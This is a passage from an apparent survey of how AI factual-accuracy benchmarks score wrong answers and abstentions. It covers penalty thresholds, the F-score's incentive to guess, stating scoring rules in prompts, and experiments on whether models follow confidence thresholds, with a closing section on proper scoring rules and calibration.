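School exams have used penalties for decades, usually to cancel out the benefit of blind guessing. If a question has k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k. With a penalty of 1/(k − 1), its expected score is

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × (1/(k − 1)) = 0.

The threshold is then 1/k, the same as the chance of guessing correctly. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, had five options per question and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) reported the decision to drop the deduction, and students first took the new version in March 2016. Kalai and colleagues list other exams that use or have used penalties, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE.

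Under such a penalty, a student needs very little confidence to gain from guessing on average. One who rules out one of the five options and guesses among the rest has a 25% chance of being right and an expected gain of 1/16 of a point. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out the best strategies for six ways of scoring tests. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, point out that under the usual formula, students who want the highest expected score never do better by leaving a question blank. They also argue that it is very hard to write good instructions for students who have other goals or who judge their own uncertainty badly. They therefore prefer to count only correct answers, which gives everyone a reason to answer every question.

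There is good evidence that penalties reward people who are more willing to guess. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave 406 people 20 history questions from SAT practice tests. Each question had four options, and some participants lost a quarter of a point for each error. Even a blind guess was worth 1/16 of a point on average for them. Without a penalty, 101 of the 102 participants answered every question. With the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84.

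Baldiga then made the participants answer all the questions and state how confident they were. They also chose whether to accept gambles with the same payoffs as the test questions. Men and women still skipped at different rates after Baldiga accounted for what they knew, and they were about equally confident. According to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, differences in attitudes to risk explain less than half of the gap in skipping. People who skipped questions also scored lower than people who knew as much but guessed.

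Rewarding abstentions can have a similar effect. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests in which half the questions gave points for an omitted answer, and found that girls omitted more answers than boys on those questions. By contrast, *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* reports that penalties did not put women at a disadvantage in its own tests, although it cites an earlier study in which male medical students had a large advantage on true-or-false exams that allowed abstaining.

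Wording can also affect whether people guess. In Baldiga's experiment, people facing the penalty skipped an average of 2.87 questions when the experimenters called them history questions, but 1.62 when they presented them as an SAT test. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports experiments in which the framing of a scoring rule affected people's tendency to guess. Deducting L for an error and awarding t for an abstention may therefore lead to different behaviour, even though the two rules are mathematically equivalent.

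An exam is supposed to measure knowledge, so it is a defect if two students who know the same amount get different scores because one is more willing to guess. This objection is weaker for AI systems because people act on a chatbot's wrong answers, which they rarely do with a student's exam answers. Users therefore need to know how willing a model is to guess, as well as how much it knows. A tester who wants to measure knowledge alone should use one of the methods from the previous section, such as rerunning the test with abstention forbidden.

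The exam formula is also of little use for open questions. A question about someone's birthday has 365 possible answers, so the formula gives a penalty of 1/364. With that penalty, a blind guess earns nothing on average, but a guess with a 1% chance of being right is still rewarded. To discourage guesses like that, the tester needs to base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer does.

### The thresholds implied by other scores

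Many scores have no explicit penalty, but each rewards answering above some level of confidence:

| Score | Answering improves it when the chance of being correct exceeds |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0% |
| F-score | Half the current F-score |
| Net score (correct minus wrong) | 50% |
| Accuracy when answering | Current accuracy when answering |
| Accuracy with abstentions counted as correct | 100%, so never |

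The net score is the case L = 1, which sets a 50% confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than no penalty, but they don't think that threshold suits every use.

When a system is scored on accuracy when answering, the confidence it needs for another answer to raise its score increases with its accuracy so far. If a system has C correct and W wrong answers, and its next answer has probability p of being right, its expected accuracy after answering is (C + p)/(C + W + 1). This is higher than before only if p exceeds C/(C + W). System B, at 90%, would therefore lower its expected accuracy by giving an answer with an 85% chance of being right. Under AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, a correct answer can score worse than an abstention. After 10 errors and 10 abstentions, the rate is 50%. Another abstention lowers it to 48%, but a correct answer leaves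 it at 50%.

SimpleQA's F-score has the opposite problem. Its formula is 2C/(N + C + W), so answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 1 to C with probability p. The expected score is therefore

2(C + p) / (N + C + W + 1),

which is an improvement when p > C/(N + C + W). That is exactly half the current F-score.

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. But 50% is only the maximum threshold, because the threshold is half the model's F-score, which can't exceed 100%. In their results, o1-preview had an F-score of 44.8%, so it would have gained from any answer with more than a 22.4% chance of being right. GPT-4o-mini had an F-score of 8.6%, so it needed only 4.3%. The F-score therefore encourages weaker models to guess more, although a wrong answer from either model would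 harm a user just as much.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result for programs that decide whether a label applies to an item. If the program's probabilities are accurate, its best threshold is half the highest F-score it can achieve. A program with no useful information should apply the label to everything. They tested this on the labelling of biomedical articles and found that when a program lost the information it needed to predict a rare label, its best strategy could be to apply that label frequently. The equivalent in SimpleQA would be a model that knows almost nothing answering every question.

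This also explains why Systems A and B have the same F-score of 60%. Half of that is 30%, which is also B's chance of being right on each hard question, so answering those questions would not change its expected F-score. Whenever two systems have the same F-score on a test, they also tie under the fixed penalty whose threshold is half that score, which here is a penalty of 3/7.

Some tests mix answerable and unanswerable questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) gives 1 point for correctly answering an answerable question and λ points for abstaining on an unanswerable one, then divides the total by the highest possible score. It uses λ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to see whether the ranking changes. Suppose a system assigns a 70% chance to a question being answerable, and a 40% chance to getting it right if it is. Answering earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points on average, and abstaining earns 0.3λ. The system should therefore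 answer if λ = 0.5 and abstain if λ = 1. But if it assigns a 100% chance to the question being answerable, it should guess whatever the value of λ, because it would expect no points for abstaining. The score tests whether a system can recognise unanswerable questions, but it doesn't discourage guessing on answerable ones.

### Choosing a penalty from the cost of errors

The penalty should reflect what happens when someone uses the answers. It compares two differences:

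L = (harm of a wrong answer compared with an abstention) / (benefit of a correct answer compared with an abstention).

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant for a figure that would take ten minutes to look up. A correct answer saves ten minutes. A wrong one ends up in a report, and correcting it leaves the worker 40 minutes worse off than if the assistant had abstained. The penalty should be 40/10 = 4, so the assistant should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

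*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same penalty to evaluate products that search a collection of documents before answering. The paper's reason is that a company's knowledge-base assistant should answer when it is at least 80% confident and otherwise decline. Starting from the threshold is often easier, since most people find it more natural to say how sure an assistant should be than to estimate a ratio of harms.

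The penalty can also be very low. If a programmer can check a suggested fix in seconds with an automatic test, a wrong suggestion does little harm, and a penalty of 0.1 would encourage the model to make any suggestion with more than a 9% chance of working. If the user has to act immediately and an abstention would be as bad as a wrong answer, the penalty should be zero. An abstention can harm the user even though it scores 0, because 0 is only the baseline for scoring right and wrong answers.

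OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. This ranking rules out L = 0 but is compatible with every positive penalty, so a tester can't use it to decide whether the confidence threshold should be 5% or 95%.

Errors on the same test can differ greatly in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning is less harmful than inventing an elevator's weight limit, and that overestimating the limit is especially dangerous. A tester could set a separate penalty for each type of question, but this requires many more judgements. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues call it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They propose telling the model the penalty instead, so that it can at least adjust to a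 known rule.

Ravikumar suggests publishing the ranking at a range of penalties. The developer of a medical assistant could then look at the results for L = 9, and the developer of a brainstorming tool could look at L = 0. This works even if the models weren't told the penalty, as long as the tester reports how many answers were correct and how many were wrong. But this method only rescores the same replies. A model that abstained on 10% of the questions might abstain more often if it were told that the penalty for errors was high.

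### When saying nothing wins

The main objection to a high penalty is that it can rank a system that never answers first. Always abstaining scores 0, and a system beats that only if C > LW, meaning its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds t. Wei and colleagues noted that with L = 9, a model would need to get at least 90% of the questions it attempted right, which none of their models did.

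Ravikumar rescored their results with lower penalties. The table shows four of the eight models, with points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
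| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

All eight models scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest at L = 2, but it answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. These models date from 2024, but four newer ones that Kalai and colleagues tested also scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports strongly negative scores at high penalties.

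A negative score can accurately reflect that a model's answers do more harm than good. If a wrong answer really does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, and a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers, its users would be better off without those answers.

But the conclusion applies only to questions like those in the test. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong, so hard questions are far more common in the test than in most people's use. A model with a negative score on SimpleQA could still be very useful in everyday work, even if the penalty is right for that work.

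A high penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. About 3% of SimpleQA items are faulty. A perfect system that answered every question and lost the point on those items would score 97 with no penalty but 97 − 9 × 3 = 70 with L = 9. A system that abstained on them would score 97 in both cases. Before using a penalty this high, a tester should check the answers marked wrong, especially when several strong models agree on them.

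A ranking at a high penalty is also a poor measure of knowledge, because it can place a system with no correct answers above one with many correct answers but too many wrong guesses. The tester should therefore publish overall accuracy and coverage next to the penalised score, and include the always-abstain score in the table. It also helps to report the penalty below which each system beats always abstaining, which is C/W. This figure is 1.5 for System A, 9 for System B, about 0.8 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and about 0.3 for o4-mini in OpenAI's comparison, and about 6.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience v1.1. A system can raise its C/W by answering only its easiest questions, so this figure shouldn't be used alone to rank systems.

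## Telling the model how it will be scored

A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it if the tester deducts 1 point for an error, but abstain if the tester deducts 3. If the tester applies a penalty without stating it in the prompt, the model's score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution happens to suit that penalty.

### What the added instruction says

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They call a question *open rubric* if the test-taker can tell how the tester will score errors and abstentions, and *closed rubric* if the question leaves this out.

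The rule appears in square brackets after the question. For a confidence threshold of 75%, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of L = 3 for errors, but the model doesn't have to work out the threshold. If errors carry no penalty, the rule is never to abstain and to make a best guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues chose to reward abstentions because they thought this made the incentive easier to understand. A small trial with deductions for errors gave similar results.

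### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to test whether a simple method for reducing false answers would raise or lower a model's score. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. This reduces false answers because a model that makes up a date will often make up a different one the second time.

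Each cell below shows the average score per question for the model alone and then with the method.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
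| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowered for every model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the first two columns imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it raised every score when the rule was stated.

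The second column shows that a penalty of 1 makes the method worthwhile even if the models aren't told about the penalty. Stating the rule mainly helps the models without the method, because they can adjust how often they abstain. Grok 4's score at L = 1, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The gains in the third column are real but small, and they come from a method other than abstention. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that column Kalai and colleagues had each model pick the better of its two answers.

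Telling a model never to abstain helps separate what it knows from how cautious it is. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini (16.0% vs. 20.6%). When told never to abstain, it abstained on only 1.5% and had higher accuracy than o4-mini (21.8% vs. 20.2%). Most of its original caution was justified, since only about 6 of the 62 extra answers it gave per 100 questions were right.

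At higher penalties, all four frontier models scored below the always-abstain score of 0 without the method. According to the figures that Moon reproduces, their scores ranged from −0.05 to −0.31 at L = 3 and from −1.01 to −1.50 at L = 9. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at L = 3 and the worst at L = 9. Its score of −1.50 means that it answered between 17% and 25% of all questions wrongly, despite the instruction to abstain unless it was at least 90% likely to be right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though they still didn't abstain enough.

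### Wording matters more than the threshold in small models

A model might abstain more under a stated rule because it compares its chance of being right with the threshold, or simply because it reacts to the mention of abstaining. Moon designed a study to distinguish these explanations, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three successive stages of training.

Moon used the same rule as Kalai and colleagues, and in some runs added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

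| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, whereas a model that followed the threshold would have abstained more.

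Raising the threshold also had little effect on some models that had more room to rise because they abstained far less than 93% of the time. Moon tried eight other open models, and in four of them, which abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the added line, raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The added line names abstention as a permitted reply and restricts the form of the reply. Naming abstention is probably the important part. When Moon instead asked for a reply of a few words, abstention at t = 75% fell to 9%. The models abstained on 55% of the questions when Moon dropped the threshold and only told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. Three other ways of stating the 75% rule gave abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%. A tester who tried only one wording could therefore mistake its effect for a property of the model.

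### Checking whether decisions follow the threshold

An abstention rate can't show whether a model is following the rule, so Moon also checked decisions on individual questions. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, its chance of being right should be below 50%. The model should therefore also decline it at a threshold of 90%.

Moon asked each question at five thresholds between 50% and 99%. Without the added line, the models broke this consistency rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40.1%. Some reversals could be noise, and stating the threshold might change how confident a model is. Still, 40% is too high for a model that is supposed to apply a fixed cut-off to a stable estimate.

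A model can pass the consistency test without following the threshold, most easily by always abstaining. With the added line, the models broke the rule on only 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions, mainly because they declined nearly everything. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 50%. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so it missed about 155 correct answers by declining.

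The models might fail because they can't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave the model a question, its own earlier answer, the scoring rule, and an estimate such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". The model then had to give the answer or abstain. With an estimate of 70%, it should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if the threshold is 90%.

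Moon measured how much more likely the models were to answer at the lower threshold than at the higher one when the stated probability lay between the two. Moon then subtracted the same difference for probabilities where the threshold shouldn't affect the decision. The score would be 1 for a model that applied the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignored the threshold. The average score was 0.037. A model whose chance of answering rose gradually with the stated probability would also score well below 1, but even a fairly gentle rise, centred on the right thresholds, would give a score of about 0.22.

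OLMo 3 did somewhat better than most, at 0.093. As the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% to 68%. In two other model families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own assessment of the answer affected its decision about as much as the stated probability did, so for them the probe isn't a pure test of whether they can apply a threshold.

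Moon also ran the probe without a real question, leaving only the numbers. The average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some models can therefore compare a probability with a threshold, but they mostly fail to do so when deciding whether to answer a real question.

### Splitting the decision into steps

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in larger models. They gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions and told them the points for a correct answer, an error and a refusal. In one version, a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When they offered the models the same payoffs in a simple gamble, with no science question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99%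 of the time.

Wu and colleagues then split the task into three prompts. The model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer given the payoffs. With 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for an error, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Describing the same steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help. Separate prompts also helped two reasoning models, raising o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. But all three models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

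The models also made the opposite mistake of refusing when they should have guessed. They refused some questions even when a correct answer earned 8 points and an error lost 1, which made a blind guess among four options worthwhile. Splitting the task lowered the average score in these low-stakes cases. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering a refusal option when guessing would raise the expected score.

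Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) spelled out the steps in the instruction in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and, in the last phase of the study, told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. However, according to Moon's summary of the study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The model should have answered every question, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

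Kumaran and colleagues also tested directly whether confidence affects abstention. They measured how the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, differed between questions it was more confident about and questions it was less confident about. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. It abstained less when they shifted its activity towards high confidence and more when they shifted it towards low confidence. This is good evidence that Gemma's abstentions depend on something like confidence. But a model can have a usable signal of this kind and still apply the wrong cut-off when deciding whether to abstain.

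### Raising the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports the clearest case of models failing to respond to stated penalties. In its test, RiskEval, ten models were told the penalty for an error, which ranged from a fraction of a point to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models abstained about as rarely as they did at low penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

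This test is harder than Kalai and colleagues' because the prompt gives the penalty but not the threshold. The prompt also asks for the model's "best answer", which may encourage it to answer rather than abstain. The result shows that models don't reliably work out the threshold from the penalty, but they might do better if the prompt stated it.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so abstaining was always right. A wrong choice carried a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points. GPT-5-mini chose one of the remaining options 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time, respectively, on questions it had consistently solved when the correct option was present.

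The abstention instruction had a larger effect. With the penalty fixed at 1 point, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option on 23.5% of these questions when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and on 12.8% when it also warned that there might be no valid option. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 31.2% to 9.1%. Even with the warning, GPT-5 chose an invalid option on 10.2% of the questions it had consistently solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

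The flat response to the penalty is weak evidence that models ignore penalties. A correct answer was nominally worth 4 points, so at the three penalties a model needed to be only 11%, 20% and 33% confident for answering to be worthwhile. A model that had worked out the answer and noticed that it was missing should have given every option almost no chance of being right, and abstained at all three penalties. The models more likely failed to recognise that no option was valid.

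Stated payoffs can still be useful as part of a longer prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) stated the payoffs, asked the model for its confidence, and gave it guidance that stressed truthfulness and humility. After a model abstained, they made it give its best guess to check whether it would have been wrong. Their prompt shifted abstentions towards questions the models would have got wrong, and the remaining answers were more accurate.

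Moon notes that the models in this study responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to the error penalty, and suggests that whether abstaining is rewarded at all matters more than the size of the reward. That would fit Moon's own results, and would also mean that two mathematically equivalent rules can produce different behaviour in models, as they can in people.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

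A tester or developer can have a separate program, rather than the model, apply the rule. The model gives an answer and an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and the program releases the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

Moon tried this with the 12 small models. Moon told each model never to abstain, then asked it in a new chat whether its answer was correct. Moon used the probability the model assigned to "true", adjusted to match how often the answers were right. The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. Scores are in points per 100 questions, calculated from Moon's averages.

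| Threshold | Coverage, own decisions | Coverage, external threshold | Score, own decisions | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

Coverage necessarily fell as the external threshold rose. The external threshold clearly improved the score at 50%, but the difference at 75% was too small to be reliable. Moon also adjusted the probabilities using answers to the same 500 questions, which a developer usually couldn't do. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA questions and applied the adjustment to PopQA questions, the external threshold at 75% accepted too many wrong answers and scored worse than always abstaining.

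RiskEval's results also improved when the researchers applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten scores, but they stayed below zero, which is worse than the models would have scored by abstaining on every question. Applying the threshold helped mostly by withholding answers, and the stated confidence wasn't a good enough guide to which answers were worth giving at such high penalties.

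### Training a model to follow the rule

Moon also trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on 2,276 trivia questions with example replies that answered or abstained according to the stated threshold. The examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%. Moon then tested the model at those thresholds and at three new ones.

| Threshold | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

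The model should have answered more questions at a 30% threshold than at a 50% threshold, but it answered fewer. It had probably learned something cruder than the rule. Only 3.3% of the examples with a 90% threshold contained an answer, so that wording nearly always appeared with an abstention.

The learned behavior was also fragile. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at 75% rose from 1% to about 94%.

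A second version trained on four thresholds did better. It answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It scored higher than always abstaining would at two thresholds it hadn't seen, 40% and 60%, but not at 75%, and it again answered nearly everything when asked for a short reply. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on only the two original thresholds, improved from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question at the unseen 75%. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so they suggest training can help but don't establish how much. Moon trained the models to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning, which would reward them for their scores, might have a different effect.

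### Why frontier models may respond more

The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested usually abstained more at higher thresholds, but the small models that Moon tested didn't. Different wording can't explain this, because Moon used the same rule. Different questions probably can't either, because when Moon ran four of the small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%.

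Model size is a plausible reason. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.01 on the probe, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.25. But responding to a supplied probability didn't guarantee better decisions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the probe, yet with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

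Frontier models also usually reason before they reply, which could let them first estimate their confidence and then compare it with the threshold. The evidence for this is mixed. The reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested still needed separate prompts, and those in RiskEval barely responded to the penalty. Developers may also have trained frontier models on similar instructions, but none of these studies can show whether they did.

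A model can score well without following the threshold. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.33 points per question at t = 75%, well above the score for always abstaining. But it abstained about as often at all three thresholds, on 40% of the questions at 50%, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%. It scored well at 75% because its usual level of caution happened to suit the penalty. Moon therefore recommends that testers report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers. This requires asking the same questions at several thresholds.

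### Most users never state a threshold

People rarely add a scoring rule when they ask a chatbot a question, and Kalai and colleagues accept that closed-rubric tests are closer to real use in this respect. But they argue that accuracy tests with no stated rule keep models permanently "in exam mode". Students guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know how the exam is marked. A stated rule lets a model make the same distinction, so it can guess on a test that rewards guessing and be more careful elsewhere.

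Telling models how they will be scored is a good answer to the problem with leaderboards. GPT-5-mini was cautious by default, but it beat o4-mini on accuracy when the prompt told both models to guess. If leaderboards stated their scoring rules to the models, developers could make models more cautious in ordinary use without dropping in the rankings.

However, an open-rubric score doesn't measure how a model behaves when nobody states a scoring rule. Judging from Kalai and colleagues' closed-rubric scores, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 33%. Users will experience that difference, so testers should also run the questions without a rule and report how often the model abstains and how often it is wrong.

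A company that builds a product on a model could state a threshold once, in the instructions sent with every request. It would need to test the complete instructions, because companies often ask for short replies, and in Moon's study that instruction alone cut average abstention from 20% to 9%.

In most conversations, a model would have to infer the stakes from the request. Wu and colleagues give the example of medical notes, where a patient's other illnesses could make a wrong decision much more harmful. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests could measure this skill by giving different questions different penalties. Wu and colleagues' tests stated the stakes only as points, so they don't show how well models handle risks described in words.

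## Scoring stated confidence instead of abstentions

A tester can require the system to answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct, instead of giving it a threshold for abstaining. Each user can then choose their own threshold and ignore answers whose stated probability falls below it.

Some tests already collect these probabilities. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) leaderboard records models' confidence in every answer but still ranks them by accuracy. To make full use of the probabilities, a tester needs a way to score them.

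### Scores that reward honest probabilities

One obvious scoring method rewards exaggerated confidence. It gives a system p points if it states a probability of p and is right, and 1 − p points if it is wrong. If a system's actual confidence is 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for stating 70%, and 0.7 points for stating 100%.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, nobody can expect to gain by misstating a probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) call a rule strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score,

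(p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A system with a 70% chance of being right should expect the following scores:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score has no term for abstention, but it follows from the penalty rule for abstentions. Under that rule, with a confidence threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1, an error loses t/(1 − t) and an abstention earns 0. Multiplying these scores by 1 − t doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, and gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error. An answer with probability c of being correct therefore earns c − t on average.

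Now suppose a system states a probability of p and users have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Users with thresholds below p accept the answer, and the others treat it as an abstention. The average score is

∫₀ᵖ (c − t) dt = cp − p²/2.

Because c is either 0 or 1, c² = c, and so

cp − p²/2 = c/2 − (p − c)²/2.

The last term is half the Brier score, and c/2 depends only on whether the answer was correct. So for any given answer, the stated probability with the best expected Brier score also serves this range of users best.

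This is a special case of an older result. Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that one general method of comparing forecasters includes both proper scoring rules and simple two-way decisions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that, subject to technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of threshold scores. They trace this yes-or-no case back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

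The term c/2 matters when comparing systems. A system that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score of 0. Its average threshold score is also 0, but on that scale 0 is only as good as always abstaining. The average threshold score is therefore better for ranking systems. It also extends naturally to refusals, which earn the same score as stating 0% confidence.

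Averaging over thresholds still requires a judgement about which users matter. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages the original penalties without multiplying by 1 − t, so at confidence p a correct answer earns p and an error earns p + ln(1 − p). An error stated at 90% confidence scores −1.4 and one at 99% scores −3.6, whereas the Brier score, where lower is better, rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 for the same errors. Both rules reward honest probabilities, but *BAS* penalises near-certain errors much more heavily because it gives more weight to users with very high thresholds.

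A tester can avoid choosing the weights by plotting the average score at every threshold, in what Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. If one system scores at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on which thresholds matter to the user.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be poorly *calibrated* or have poor *discrimination*. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Its confidence has good discrimination if right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

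To measure calibration error, testers usually group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 50% means that stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

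System A from the first section correctly answers 90% of the 50 easy questions and 30% of the 50 hard ones. The table shows how it would score if it gave the same answers but stated different probabilities.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Average threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 40 points | 50% | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Always 60% | 0 points | 50% | 0.240 | 0.180 |
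| 99% if easy, 60% if hard | 19.5 points | 81% | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 90% if easy, 30% if hard | 0 points | 81% | 0.150 | 0.225 |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A user who accepts only answers with at least 75% confidence would reject all 100 of System A's answers if it stated 60% for each, but would accept the 50 easy ones if it stated 90% for those and 30% for the rest.

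Real confidence measures can differ in the same way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with how often its repeated answers agreed. Both measures had calibration errors of about 4 percentage points, but agreement between answers did more than twice as well on a measure of how much accuracy varies with confidence.

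Poor calibration is easier to repair than a poor ranking of answers by confidence. If a tester finds that a model is right 82% of the time when it says 98%, a program can replace 98% with 82%. But if the model often gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, an adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order can't fix that.

### Confidence ratings in forensic science

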